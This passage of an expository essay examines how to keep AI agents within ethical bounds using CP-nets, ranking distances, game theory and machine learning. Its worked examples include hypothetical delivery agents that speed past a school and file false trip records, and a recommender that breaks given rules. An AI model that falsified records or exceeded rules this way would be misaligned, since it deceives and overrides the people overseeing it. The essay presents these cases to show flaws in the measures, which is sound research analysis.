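For complete rankings, the normalised Kendall tau distance is the probability that the two rankings order a random pair of options differently. But the delivery agent doesn't face random pairs. On most days it can choose any of the eight outcomes, so only its top-ranked outcome matters.

The best reply is that the rest of the order matters when the top outcome isn't available, as P3 shows. If roadworks close the detour, P3's agent speeds past the school and files a false record, whereas an agent following E would drive at a legal speed and tell the truth. A test that flags P3 for closer inspection has therefore detected a real problem.

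How much it matters depends on how often the detour closes. Suppose it closes on one trip in twenty and nothing else limits the agent. If each agent follows its preferences, P3's does wrong on 5 per cent of trips and P4's on 95 per cent, because P4's agent is honest only when the detour is closed. All three measures still put P4 closer to E. None of them accounts for how likely the agent is to face a given choice.

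Comparing the choices from every menu, as Nishimura and Ok do, at least takes account of where a reversal occurs, which *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) also emphasises. Like the standard distance, this one can be computed in time polynomial in the number of options, because a formula avoids the need to list every menu. Eight outcomes give 247 menus with at least two members. With the networks linearised in the order R, S, D, P3's choices differ from E's on 11 menus, P4's on 64 and P2's on 85. This places P3 closest to E and P2 farthest away, which is the right order for an agent that usually has every option open.

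Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024), in *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance*, generalise this measure by letting the user weight each menu size and each option. If a designer put all the weight on the full menu, P3 would be at distance zero from E. But the measure would no longer be a metric, and Loreggia and colleagues require one. Any metric must put P3 at a nonzero distance from E, even if P3's agent never meets a closed road. The distance between best outcomes that Alkhiri and Mouhoub propose also gives 0 for P3, and 1 for both P2 and P4.

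Comparing choices doesn't measure how serious a violation is, though. A company that departs from E only by preferring the short route chooses differently from E on 225 of the 247 menus, compared with 85 for P2, simply because route comes first in the linearisation.

### Giving serious violations more weight

Counting every pair equally is an assumption, which *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (2012) traces to one of the axioms behind the Kendall tau distance. That assumption is unsuitable when the weight of a swap should depend on which items are involved or where they rank, as in a moral code that treats lying as worse than not taking a detour.

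*Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) offers three kinds of weight, designed for comparing lists of search results. The first gives each item a weight and multiplies the weights of the two items in every inverted pair. This goes wrong in the delivery example. If outcomes with a false record weigh 10 and the others weigh 1, a disagreement about honesty adds 10 to the distance (10 × 1), while a disagreement about which route to take while lying adds 100 (10 × 10).

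Their second kind gives each pair a weight based on how different the two items are, so swapping two near-identical search results adds little to the distance. This kind suits ethics better, and the designer can choose the weights freely because the weighted count satisfies the triangle inequality whatever they are. Suppose a pair has weight 10 if the two outcomes differ in the record and 1 otherwise. With these weights, KTD puts P2 at 0.6 and the company that only wants the short route at 0.273, so a threshold of 0.3 separates them. No threshold could do so without weights, because both were at 0.375.

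P4's distance from E rises only to 0.192, and even an infinite weight would not raise it above 0.21. P4's agent tells lies in the most common situation, but the network agrees with E on most pairs that involve honesty, and those pairs gain weight too.

The third kind gives more weight to swaps near the top of the ranking, which is the obvious remedy for P4. Such weights are still in use. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026), for example, includes a version in which each position weighs half as much as the one above it. In general the designer has to choose a weight for every place but the first, which means 1,023 weights for ten features, and *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) notes that it isn't obvious how to tune them. A partial order also has no numbered places, so the designer must linearise it first, and the feature order again affects the result.

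Weights can therefore correct many of these failures, but pair costs and position weights correct different ones, so an ethical distance probably needs both. The cost of 10 for dishonesty is also a moral judgement, just as the weight $\lambda$ in a single utility function is, so anyone who chose CP-nets to avoid putting numbers on duties still has to put them in the distance.

### What would justify a threshold?

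Rossi and Mattei give no values for either threshold and no method for choosing them. They leave the relative weight of preferences and ethics as an open question. The cases above suggest that no single value works for all networks. With KTD at $p = 0.5$, for example, a single reversed preference between two networks without arrows always produces a distance above 0.25, however many features there are. Any threshold up to 0.25 therefore admits only networks identical to the ethical one. A threshold high enough to admit one reversed preference admits any single reversal, including a preference for false records.

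Research on reward learning, in which an AI system infers from data what it should maximise, has a clearer standard for a useful distance. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that two reward functions can be very close numerically and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders. For example, multiplying any reward function by a tiny positive number and by the negative of that number gives two almost equal functions with opposite rankings. They therefore want a distance that limits *regret*, the amount of true reward an agent loses by maximising the wrong function. Their measures bound the worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance guarantees similar behaviour.

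CP-nets contain no magnitudes, so regret has no direct equivalent. But a weaker guarantee is available for O-CPD. Suppose that the best outcomes of the two networks first differ at the $k$-th of $m$ two-valued features. They agree on all earlier features, so both sweeps read the same row of that feature's table, and the row must differ. The feature has at most $k - 1$ parents and exactly $m - k$ features after it. By the formula for O-CPD, this row alone reverses at least $2^{2m-2k}$ pairs, so

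$$\text{O-CPD} \;\ge\; \frac{2^{2m-2k}}{2^{m-1}(2^m-1)} \;>\; 2^{1-2k}.$$

So if the distance is at most $2^{1-2k}$, the first $k$ features have their ethical values in the agent's best outcome. The limits are 1/2 for one feature, 1/8 for two and 1/32 for three. A threshold of 0.2 therefore guarantees the ethical value of only the first feature. Guaranteeing all the features in a ten-feature problem would require a threshold of at most about 0.000002.

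This gives some support to the reply that a designer can put the most serious feature first. With the record first, P2's distance rises to 0.571 and P2 fails. Any network that passes must prefer a truthful record, and must do so in all circumstances because the first feature has no parents. But the designer could check this without a distance, by reading the single row for the record in the company's table.

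The reply also has limits. In P4 the record depends on route and speed, so no permitted order puts it first. A code may also have several grave duties, and only one can come first. Finally, the seriousness of a breach can depend on the combination of features. For example, speeding is worse past a school than on an empty road, and an order of features can't represent this.

A less obvious problem is that an order that suits the first step does not suit the search. P2 now fails the network test, but a search with a decision threshold of one feature still accepts its false record. The search settles the first conflicts in the list in the agent's favour, so if honesty comes first, a dishonest company gets its false records before anything else. The designer can avoid this by counting places in E's linearised order instead of differing features. With the record first, $rsd'$ is four places down,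 and a threshold of two places rejects every outcome with a false record.

### Adding hard constraints

The last reply is to forbid the worst violations and use the distance for the rest. The formal tools exist, since Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2009) proposed a framework that combines conditional preferences with hard and soft constraints, because many real problems contain all three.

If the designer forbids false records, the agents with P2 and P4 both choose $rsd$ without a threshold. This constraint doesn't slow the search, because the agent can fix the record to $d$ and sweep through the other features.

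The distance should then ignore the forbidden outcomes. P2 and P4 agree with E completely on the four that remain, so their KTD falls to zero. Including the forbidden outcomes would keep P2's KTD at 0.375 because of options P2 can no longer take. P3's KTD over the permitted outcomes is 1.5/6 = 0.25, because P3 would still speed past the school if the detour closed. P3 would pass at a threshold of 0.3 but go to the search at 0.2.

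This reply protects better than the other two against the false records in P2 and P4, but it covers only the prohibitions that somebody has thought to list. It also moves the most important moral judgements out of the ethical CP-net and into a separate list. The distance then applies only to priorities where a designer can accept some deviation, and somebody still has to decide whether an agent that would speed past a school on one trip in twenty is close enough.

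## What does game theory contribute?

The two-network procedure involves a single agent, and nobody else acts between that agent's choice and the result. The procedure takes its networks from preference reasoning and its distances from social choice, the theory of combining many people's rankings into a group decision. Game theory studies decisions in which several parties act and each one's result depends on what the others do. It isn't part of the procedure, but it has moral concepts that the procedure lacks, and it can be used to analyze what happens when several such agents interact.

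In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) describe two routes to a general method for moral decisions. One extends game theory to cover moral considerations, and the other trains a classifier on dilemmas that people have labelled with their own judgements. The aim is to avoid writing ad hoc rules for every application. Rational choice already has a general theory, so a better algorithm for one problem can help with many others, but moral choice has no such theory.

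The game-theoretic and machine learning approaches could each use the other's results. A program could analyse a dilemma with a game-theoretic moral concept and pass the verdict, "right" or "wrong", to the classifier as one input feature among several. The classifier's results could show which moral considerations the concept leaves out. For instance, if people kept condemning actions that the concept labels right, and all those actions broke a promise, the concept would probably need a way to represent promises. Conitzer and colleagues propose this as a research plan and don't test it. They describe Rossi's work on preferences and moral orderings as a related but distinct problem in social choice.

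### The trust game

Their main example is an experiment from economics. Player 1 receives \$100 and may hand any part of it back to the experimenter, who triples that part and gives it to player 2. Player 2 may then return any part of the tripled money to player 1. If player 1 gives \$50, player 2 receives \$150. If player 2 then returns \$75, player 1 ends with \$125 and player 2 with \$75, so both gain from player 1's trust.

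The standard way to solve such a game is *backward induction*, which starts from the last move. If player 2 cares only about his own money, he returns nothing, whatever he receives. Player 1 foresees this, so she gives nothing and keeps her \$100. But people generally give money in both roles. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that limited reasoning explains this, because the game is so simple. They think it more likely that many people consider it wrong for player 2 to keep everything.

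One repair is to add altruism to the payoffs. Suppose player 2 values each dollar that player 1 has as much as $a$ dollars of his own. Returning a dollar then costs him one dollar and is worth $a$ dollars to him, so he returns nothing if $a$ is below 1 and everything if it is above 1. A preference for equal shares does better, since after a gift of \$50 it would lead him to return \$50, leaving both players with \$100.

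Both repairs look only at the final amounts. Suppose a clerk's mistake, rather than player 1's decision, had turned \$50 of her money into \$150 of his. The possible final amounts are the same as before, so either repair predicts the same return. Keeping the \$150 might still be ungenerous, but he would not be betraying her, because she never trusted him with it. According to Conitzer and colleagues, you betray somebody when they knowingly enable you either to benefit you both or to benefit yourself even more at their serious expense, and you do the latter. Whether an act fits this description depends on what the players could otherwise have expected, which a designer learns only by solving the game. The designer can therefore write altruism into the payoffs beforehand, but has to assess betrayal while solving the game.

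### Solving the game more than once

Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008), in *An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games*, proposed a method that solves the game, revises the players' preferences based on the solution, and solves it again. In Conitzer and colleagues' summary, the revision makes player 2 want player 1 to receive at least what she could have had in the previous solution, unless this would leave him with less than that solution would have given him.

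The table applies that summary literally to a simplified trust game. Player 1 gives multiples of \$50, and player 2 returns multiples of \$100, keeping as much as his revised preferences allow.

| Round | What player 2 wants to secure | His return on \$50 given | His return on \$100 given | What player 1 gives | Final amounts (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only his own money | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 | \$100, \$0 |
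| 2 | at least \$100 for player 1 | \$100 | \$100 | \$50 | \$150, \$50 |
| 3 | at least \$150 for player 1 and \$50 for himself | \$100 | \$200 | \$100 | \$200, \$100 |

A fourth round changes nothing, so the process ends with player 1 trusting player 2 completely and doubling her money.

This good outcome depends on the size of the steps. If player 2 can return any amount, he refunds exactly what player 1 gave, and she ends the second round with \$100 whatever she does. She has no reason of her own to give anything, although her choice determines whether he ends with nothing or with as much as \$200. *On “Indifference” and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* (Megiddo, 2023) argues that players can rationally settle such ties by considering the other players' utilities. If she settles the tie in his favour, he gains \$200 and she gains nothing. The revised preferences ensure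 that trusting him doesn't leave her worse off, but they don't require him to share the gains.

The concept also covers only two players with *perfect information*, meaning that each can observe everything that has happened so far, as in chess but not in poker. Conitzer and colleagues list more players and hidden information as directions for research. The logic in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) covers groups of agents and imperfect information, but it describes when an agent or a group is forced to choose knowingly which of several statements will be true. It identifies these dilemmas but does not recommend a choice.

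### Doing and allowing

Some moral distinctions don't appear in the game. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a runaway train that will kill one person unless player 1 diverts it onto another track, where it will kill someone else. Many people, including many philosophers, think diverting the train is wrong because it does harm, while leaving it alone only allows harm. But the game tree has two branches, each with one death, that differ only in the victim's name. The labels describing player 1's actions are formally not part of the game.

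Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one action at every decision point as the "passive" one, so that a solution concept could treat harm from active choices more severely. They add that the representation might need to record what each person deserves, at least when this depends on events before the game began.

A CP-net can represent the distinction without extension. The designer adds a feature for whether the agent intervenes and an ethical preference for not intervening when the number of deaths is the same. But the designer must first know that the distinction matters.

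### CP-nets as games

CP-nets and game theory are exactly linked, though the link concerns optimal outcomes and not ethics. In *Comparing the notions of optimality in CP-nets, strategic games and soft constraints*, Apt, Rossi and Venable (2007) expanded a result from their short paper *CP-nets and Nash equilibria*. The result uses the *pure Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices, made without randomising, in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

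To turn a CP-net $N$ into a game $G(N)$, treat each feature as a player and its values as the player's options. Given everyone else's choices, a player ranks its options by the row of its table that its parents' values select. Then, for every outcome $o$,

$$o \text{ is undominated in } N \iff o \text{ is a pure Nash equilibrium of } G(N).$$

An outcome of a CP-net is undominated exactly when no change to a single feature improves it, which is also the condition for an equilibrium in the corresponding game. Apt and colleagues show that games can also be translated into CP-nets. They assume that every row of a preference table strictly ranks all the values, which excludes ties and empty rows.

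In the conditional version of the delivery company's preferences, with the record held fixed, the "route player" prefers the school street, $r'$, at either speed. The "speed player" prefers the legal speed, $s$, on the school street and the illegal speed, $s'$, on the detour, $r$. The only equilibrium is $r's$, which is also the network's best outcome. A game theorist could find it by deleting $r$, which the route player never chooses, and then $s'$, which the speed player has no reason to choose once $r$ is gone. The sweep through the network follows the same steps.

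The link is useful for computation. Apt and colleagues show that deleting values that are never a best response preserves all undominated outcomes, even in networks with cycles, where the sweep can't be used. The sweep, in turn, finds the unique equilibrium of any game whose players can be arranged in levels, with each player's preferences depending only on choices at earlier levels.

Game theory doesn't provide a moral standard. The best outcome of the ethical network, $rsd$, is an equilibrium of the game built from that network, and speeding past the school, $r's'd$, is an equilibrium of the game built from the company's original preferences. The theorem applies equally to both and gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

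The *prisoner's dilemma*, another of Apt and colleagues' examples, shows how far an equilibrium can be from what anyone wants. This version keeps their payoffs but replaces the prisoners with the vans of two rival companies, A and B. A van that has the school street to itself delivers first and wins the other company's customers, but if both vans use the street, they delay each other.

| | B takes the detour ($b$) | B takes the school street ($b'$) |
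|---|---|---|
| A takes the detour ($a$) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A takes the school street ($a'$) | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company does better on the school street whatever the other does. The corresponding CP-net therefore has two features, no arrows, and the preferences $a' \succ a$ and $b' \succ b$. Its best outcome is $a'b'$, which is also the game's only equilibrium, although both companies would prefer $ab$.

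The CP-net ranks these two outcomes the wrong way round. In the chain $a'b' \succ a'b \succ ab$, the first comparison follows B's preference and the second follows A's, so the order as a whole is neither company's preference. The game itself doesn't rank these outcomes, because each player ranks only its own options. Apt and colleagues note that their games therefore have no counterpart to *Pareto efficiency*, the property that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The translation preserves which outcomes are undominated, but the rest of the order is not a judgement about what is good for the players.

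Some networks have no equilibrium. If van B wants to follow van A and van A wants to avoid van B, one of them always has a reason to change streets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* explains that many games lack a pure equilibrium but have a *mixed* one, in which players choose at random with certain probabilities. Apt and colleagues can't use mixed equilibria, because averaging over random choices requires numerical payoffs, which a CP-net doesn't have.

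Optimal outcomes and equilibria are more closely linked for weighted constraints, which suit utilitarian theories. Apt and colleagues turn each variable into a player whose payoff depends on the penalties that involve it. Every outcome with the lowest total penalty is both an equilibrium and Pareto efficient. Their example of two variables also has an equilibrium that isn't optimal. The players incur a penalty of 10 if they choose differently, 3 if both choose $a$, and 1 if both choose $b$. Both choosing $a$ is an equilibrium because neither player can reduce the penalty by switching alone.

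### When several ethically bounded agents meet

Rossi and Mattei warned that a system made of ethically bounded parts may not itself be ethically bounded. This can happen with the two vans. Suppose each company's agent follows the two-network procedure with the thresholds used earlier, 0.3 for the networks and one differing feature for the decision. Both agents use the same ethical network, in which both vans should avoid the school street, so its best outcome is $ab$.

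Agent A wants the school street for itself and the detour for its rival, so its preferences are $a' \succ a$ and $b \succ b'$. Their KTD from the ethical network is 0.5, so they fail the first test. The agent then searches its outcomes from most to least preferred. The first is $a'b$, which differs from $ab$ in one feature, so the agent accepts it and sends its van past the school. Agent B likewise accepts $ab'$, so both vans drive past the school.

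Each agent kept to its decision threshold, but their combined outcome exceeds it, because $a'b'$ differs from $ab$ in two features. Neither agent would have accepted that outcome, and neither company wanted it. The procedure assumes that the agent can bring about the outcome it selects, but here each agent controls only half of it. With ten companies, ten vans could go past the school on the same reasoning.

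Results like this don't require bad motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes an army of brave soldiers who would all prefer to stand and fight, but each sees no point in dying alone, so they all run away. Armies have long dealt with this problem by executing deserters, which changes the soldiers' payoffs without making them braver.

Suppose the agents try to avoid the problem by predicting each other, and agent A expects B to take the school street. The outcomes still open to A are $ab'$ and $a'b'$. If the designer measures distance from $ab$, then $a'b'$ is two features away. Because B's breach counts towards A's limit, A must take the detour, where its payoff is 0. If the designer measures from the best outcome still available, $ab'$, then $a'b'$ is one feature away and A may take the school street too. The first rule penalises an agent for its rival's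 conduct, while the second lets every agent breach a duty because the others do. Rossi and Mattei defined the threshold for a single agent, so their procedure doesn't specify which rule to use.

A decision threshold of zero would send both vans on the detour, but it would also rule out all compromise. The companies might do better to agree on what to tell their agents. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study players who each delegate a game to a trusted representative, and look for improvements that make no player worse off. This condition doesn't cover people who aren't players, such as the children at the school.

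### From moral solution concepts to moral rewards

Conitzer later became more cautious about formal theories. In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2023), he observed that logic, probability and strategic reasoning each have a clean mathematical framework, while moral reasoning has none that is broadly accepted, and he thought one was unlikely to appear soon. He considered learning from human beings perhaps the most promising approach for now. In a footnote, he cited the concept he developed with Letchford and Jain as an example of a framework for one ethical issue. He wrote that such frameworks may be more likely to succeed but will "necessarily have limited use".

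Other researchers have kept the games and replaced the solution concepts with *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, report that agents rewarded only with their own payoffs often learn to defect in social dilemmas, which for the vans would mean taking the school street. They describe experiments that replace this reward with a moral one. Three of their definitions give van A the following rewards, where $x$ and $y$ are the two companies' payoffs and $\xi$ is a fixed bonus:

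| Moral reward for A | Both detour | Only A on the school street | Only B on the school street | Both on the school street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: $x + y$ | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Equality: $1 - \lvert x-y\rvert/(x+y)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kindness: $\xi$ for taking the detour | $\xi$ | 0 | $\xi$ | 0 |

With the utilitarian or the kindness reward, A does better on the detour whatever B does. The equality reward only gives the vans a reason to choose the same route, so both taking the school street is as good an equilibrium as both taking the detour. A fourth definition penalises defection against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. Like betrayal, this depends on past conduct, which payoffs alone can't capture.

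In the experiments, every type of moral agent could learn to cooperate fully, given enough exploration and time. The equality agent learned least efficiently, perhaps partly because of its two equilibria.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma using moral rewards. The training could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to several other games of the same simple form. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training GPT-4o, now an old model, on choices calculated from an economic utility function that was either self-interested or included a moral component.

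Good behaviour in a few simple games is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. *MoralReason* (2025) tests broader transfer, using questions and answers instead of games, and reports that models trained on a chosen moral framework applied it to scenarios they had not seen.

Three papers from 2026 examine what the reward should contain. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, altruistic preferences led learning agents to contribute to a public good, and fairness preferences led them to reciprocate. *Fairness over Equality* considers dilemmas between players in unequal positions, where rewarding equal payoffs may be the wrong incentive. The utilitarian and equality rewards also require each agent to know what the others received. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tries to achieve cooperation without that information.

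These experiments test moral rewards, not the two-network procedure. Adding a moral reward to the agent's ordinary one brings back the single utility function and its weight $\lambda$. The utilitarian reward is also a sum of only the players' payoffs. If the school street were wide enough for both vans to save time there, a utilitarian agent trained on the companies' payoffs would learn to use it, because that sum leaves out the children's safety.

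## What does machine learning contribute?

The two-network procedure needs two CP-nets and a distance between them, and researchers have trained programs to supply both. They have also trained agents to respect ethical limits without CP-nets, an idea close to Conitzer and colleagues' proposal to train a classifier on labelled dilemmas.

### Predicting the distance

*CPMetric*, written in 2018 and published in 2020, presents a *siamese* neural network. Two copies of the same encoder each convert one CP-net into a short list of numbers. Further layers use both lists to predict the KTD between the two CP-nets.

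The input represents each CP-net as two matrices. One describes the arrows, and the other holds the preference tables, with a row for each feature and a column for every combination of the other features' values. The delivery agent's ethical network, E, has three rows in its preference tables, but the second matrix needs 3 × 4 = 12 entries because it repeats each preference for all four combinations. A CP-net with seven features needs 448 entries, and one with twenty needs about 10.5 million, so the encoding loses the compactness that made CP-nets attractive.

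The researchers generated 1,000 random CP-nets for each size from four to seven features. Only 488 exist with three features. They held back a tenth for testing and computed the exact KTD between pairs of the rest, which gave about 800,000 training samples for each size above three. In some versions, they first trained the encoder to compress and reconstruct a CP-net. The table gives the best version's mean absolute error on the scale from 0 to 1, and the time to judge which of two CP-nets is closer to a third.

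| Features | Error, CPMetric | Error, I-CPD | Time, CPMetric | Time, I-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.09 ms | 0.69 ms |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.053 | 0.10 ms | 1.09 ms |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.10 ms | 1.85 ms |
| 6 | 0.026 | 0.041 | 0.11 ms | 3.16 ms |
| 7 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.14 ms | 4.65 ms |

It is impressive that 900 training CP-nets are enough for the neural network, CPMetric, at seven features, where more than $5 \times 10^{40}$ CP-nets exist. But CPMetric's error stays level from four features on, while I-CPD's keeps falling, so the gap shrinks from 0.028 to 0.012. On the easier task of placing the distance in one of ten equal intervals, the gap has almost closed at seven features, where CPMetric is off by 0.326 intervals on average and I-CPD by 0.334. The paper says that CPMetric's F-score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100 per cent, is above 70 per cent at every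 size, but its own results show at most 69 per cent for seven features, compared with about 19 per cent for random guessing.

A fast estimate would help most with larger networks, but training also becomes slow for them because every training pair needs an exact KTD. Loreggia's group measured about 33 seconds per pair for networks with nine features. At that speed, labelling all the pairs among 900 networks would take one processor about 155 days. *CPMetric* suggests training an encoder on small networks and reusing it for larger ones, but leaves this for future work.

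A single agent also gains little from the speed. It compares its two networks once and relies on the result until one of them changes, so it can wait 33 seconds. The estimate would be more useful to a service that checks thousands of users' networks against the same ethical network.

### What an error near the threshold would do

If the network threshold is 0.3 and the true distance is 0.32, the preferences should fail. If CPMetric's errors for seven features follow a bell curve, it would wrongly pass about a quarter of such networks, and about 6 per cent of those at a true distance of 0.35. The trained model always gives the same answer for a given pair, so an agent that passes by mistake keeps acting on preferences it should have had to compromise.

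A designer could compute the exact KTD whenever the estimate is within, say, 0.1 of the threshold. This would catch most mistakes with little extra computation, but only if CPMetric's errors are as small at low distances, where it saw few training examples, as they are on average. When the researchers balanced the training and test sets by discarding examples with more common distances, the error, measured in intervals, rose from 0.27 to 0.63 for three features and from 0.25 to 0.50 for four.

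The design also doesn't guarantee that the estimate is a metric. The final layers receive the two encoded networks side by side, so swapping the networks may change the estimate. The estimate may also be nonzero when the networks are identical. Even a perfect estimate would have KTD's faults, such as placing P4, whose agent falsifies the record of every ordinary trip, very close to E.

### How many questions does it take to learn a CP-net?

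In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) measured how much information a learner needs. They considered *swaps*, which are comparisons between two outcomes that differ in one feature. Their main measure is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of swaps for which every combination of answers fits some CP-net. A learner who knows some of the answers in such a set cannot deduce the others with certainty.

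For acyclic networks with $n$ two-valued features, the VC dimension is $2^n - 1$. If no feature has more than $k$ parents, it is at least

$$(n-k)\,2^k + 2^k - 1.$$

Both expressions equal the number of table rows in the largest network of that kind. This makes sense because each row is a separate fact about the person. Three features allow up to seven rows. Twenty features allow up to 1,048,575 rows with no limit on parents, but only 75 if each feature has at most two parents. Alanazi and colleagues cite a classical result that the worst-case number of questions is at least 0.415 times the VC dimension. For twenty features, that is at least about 435,000 questions without the limit and 32 with it.

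The questions can take two forms. In a *membership query*, a person says which of two outcomes is better. In an *equivalence query*, the person sees a complete network and gives a counterexample if it is wrong. Koriche and Zanuttini had earlier shown that equivalence queries alone are not enough for efficient learning, but that when both kinds are used, the number of questions need only grow with the logarithm of the number of features. Alanazi and colleagues used only membership queries, which are easier to put to real people. They showed that their method is near-optimal, although no method limited to these queries can achieve logarithmic growth.

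A simple scheme shows why so few questions are enough when each feature has at most one parent. To learn the ethical preference about speed, the learner asks about it twice, once with all the other features at one value and once with all of them at the opposite value. If the answers agree, speed has no parent. If they differ, one of the other features is its parent, and the learner can find it by switching half of the candidates at a time. Repeating this for every feature takes six questions for E and at most 135 for twenty features.

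The limit on parents can make the learner miss exceptions, though. Suppose a code lets ambulance drivers break the speed limit only if they are carrying a patient and the road is clear. The learner might ask first about a patient on a busy road and then about a clear road with no patient. The answer is "keep to the speed limit" both times, so the learner concludes that the rule has no exceptions. Moral rules often have exceptions that need several conditions at once, and a learner with a low limit on parents is likely to miss them.

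Learning an agent's preferences from observed choices is harder than learning them by asking. As Alanazi and colleagues report, Dimopoulos and colleagues showed that checking whether a given network fits a set of recorded preferences is NP-hard, even when each feature has at most two parents and the outcomes compared differ in at most two features. If all the examples are swaps, meaning pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature, an efficient method can learn a network that is probably approximately correct. But a company's delivery log records what a driver did on each trip, and the alternatives usually differed from that in several features.

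### Wrong answers

People make mistakes and change their minds, and one wrong answer can introduce a false dependency rather than just one wrong row. Suppose the scheme above is learning E, and the person answers the second question about speed carelessly, so that the answer differs from the first. The learner then looks for a parent that doesn't exist. Depending on what it asks next, it picks the route or the record and draws an arrow from there to speed. In the resulting network, for example, speeding is better than keeping to the limit as long as the record is false. By my calculation, this one mistake in seven answers produces a network whose KTD from E is 4.5/23 = 0.196, about two-thirds of a threshold of 0.3.

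Asking a doubtful question again would expose a random slip, but not a mistake the person makes every time. Alanazi and colleagues considered an adversary who chooses a limited number of answers to corrupt, and showed that their method for networks with at most one parent per feature can still work under certain assumptions. Other researchers have accepted an approximate network. Labernia and colleagues, for example, treated the differences between users as noise around one network for the whole group, and proved that their method comes close to that network.

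Treating disagreement as noise in an ethical network amounts to deciding that the minority is mistaken, though it is reasonable for a shop that wants to serve its average customer.

### Learning ethics from people who behave badly

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) used combined records of human behaviour to teach an agent ethics. The agent earned an extra reward when its action matched what people did in ethically relevant situations. In three simulated scenarios involving fetching milk and driving, the agent could make more positive choices, such as saving others, than the people it learned from. But the approach assumes that most of the examples are ethical.

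The two-network procedure is especially vulnerable if this assumption fails, because the agent appears more ethical as bad conduct becomes more widespread. Suppose a designer learns the ethical network from the trips of a hundred drivers, and sixty of them speed on the school street and record it truthfully. A majority vote on each row then produces the company's own preferences, P1. The distance from P1 to this "ethical" network is zero, so the agent passes at any threshold and speeds past the school.

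The logs show what Sen called ranking C, the ranking implicit in what people do, but the designer wanted M, the morally best ranking. Asking people what drivers ought to do would give better evidence for M, though their answers have problems too. At the least, the evidence for the ethical network should not come from the behaviour the network is meant to check.

Good behaviour is also incomplete evidence. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) point out a basic problem with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. If a driver always chooses $rsd$, we learn that it is the best outcome but not whether a false record is worse than speeding. An agent that has to compromise needs to know how the second-best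 options compare.

### Learning limits without a CP-net

The film recommender that Rossi and Mattei described learns its limits directly, without an ethical network. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) built it as a *contextual bandit* in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*. A contextual bandit receives a description of the situation, picks one option and learns the reward for that option only, so it has to try options to find out how good they are.

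Training has two phases. In the first, a teacher tells the program whether each choice it makes is allowed, and the program learns to predict the teacher's verdict. In the second, the teacher is gone, and the program learns rewards from the users. It then picks the option with the highest value of

$$\sigma\, r + (1-\sigma)\, e,$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward, $e$ is the predicted verdict (1 for allowed, 0 for forbidden) and the designer sets $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the program follows only the teacher, and at 1 only the rewards.

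To test it, Balakrishnan and colleagues took film ratings by 100 real users, filled in the missing ratings and gave each user a random age. They made up rules about which genres suit which age groups. The program saw only examples, not the rules. With 100,000 randomly chosen examples, it performed as follows over 50,000 recommendations. *Regret* is the average reward it missed, so lower is better.

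| Setting | Average regret | Forbidden recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Given the rules explicitly | 0.229 | 0 |
| $\sigma = 0$ | 0.277 | 0 |
| $\sigma = 0.25$ | 0.222 | 0 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.193 | 212 |
| $\sigma = 0.75$ | 0.181 | 2,417 |
| $\sigma = 1$ | about 0.18 | 27,654 |

At a setting of 0.25, the program did as well as one given the rules. Raising the setting from 0.75 to 1 produced eleven times as many violations and essentially no extra reward. With only 5,000 examples, the 0.25 setting produced 258 violations, still about half a per cent.

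How the program explored also mattered. When it chose its own training examples with a standard bandit method, it still made 542 violations at 0.25 after 100,000 examples, which surprised Balakrishnan and colleagues. A likely reason is that the method mostly picks options it already predicts are allowed, so it sees too few forbidden ones to learn the boundary.

The second test used patient data on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and is hard to dose. The researchers added two invented patient characteristics and a rule that patients with both should not receive the drug. At a setting of 0.25, after 50,000 examples, the program broke the rule about 1,500 times in 20,000 trials, or for 7.5 per cent of all patients. The rate must be higher among the patients the rule protects. The researchers count this as a good result because the program could earn more reward only by breaking the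 rule. It would be unacceptable in medical practice, particularly because a programmer could write the rule in one line.

### A blending weight and a distance threshold

In their theorems, Balakrishnan and colleagues call $\sigma$ a "distance threshold", but it works differently from the thresholds of the two-network procedure. Dividing the formula by $\sigma$ gives

$$r + \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}\, e,$$

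which is the single utility function again, with $\lambda = (1-\sigma)/\sigma$. A setting of 0.25 corresponds to $\lambda = 3$ and a setting of 0.75 to $\lambda = 1/3$.

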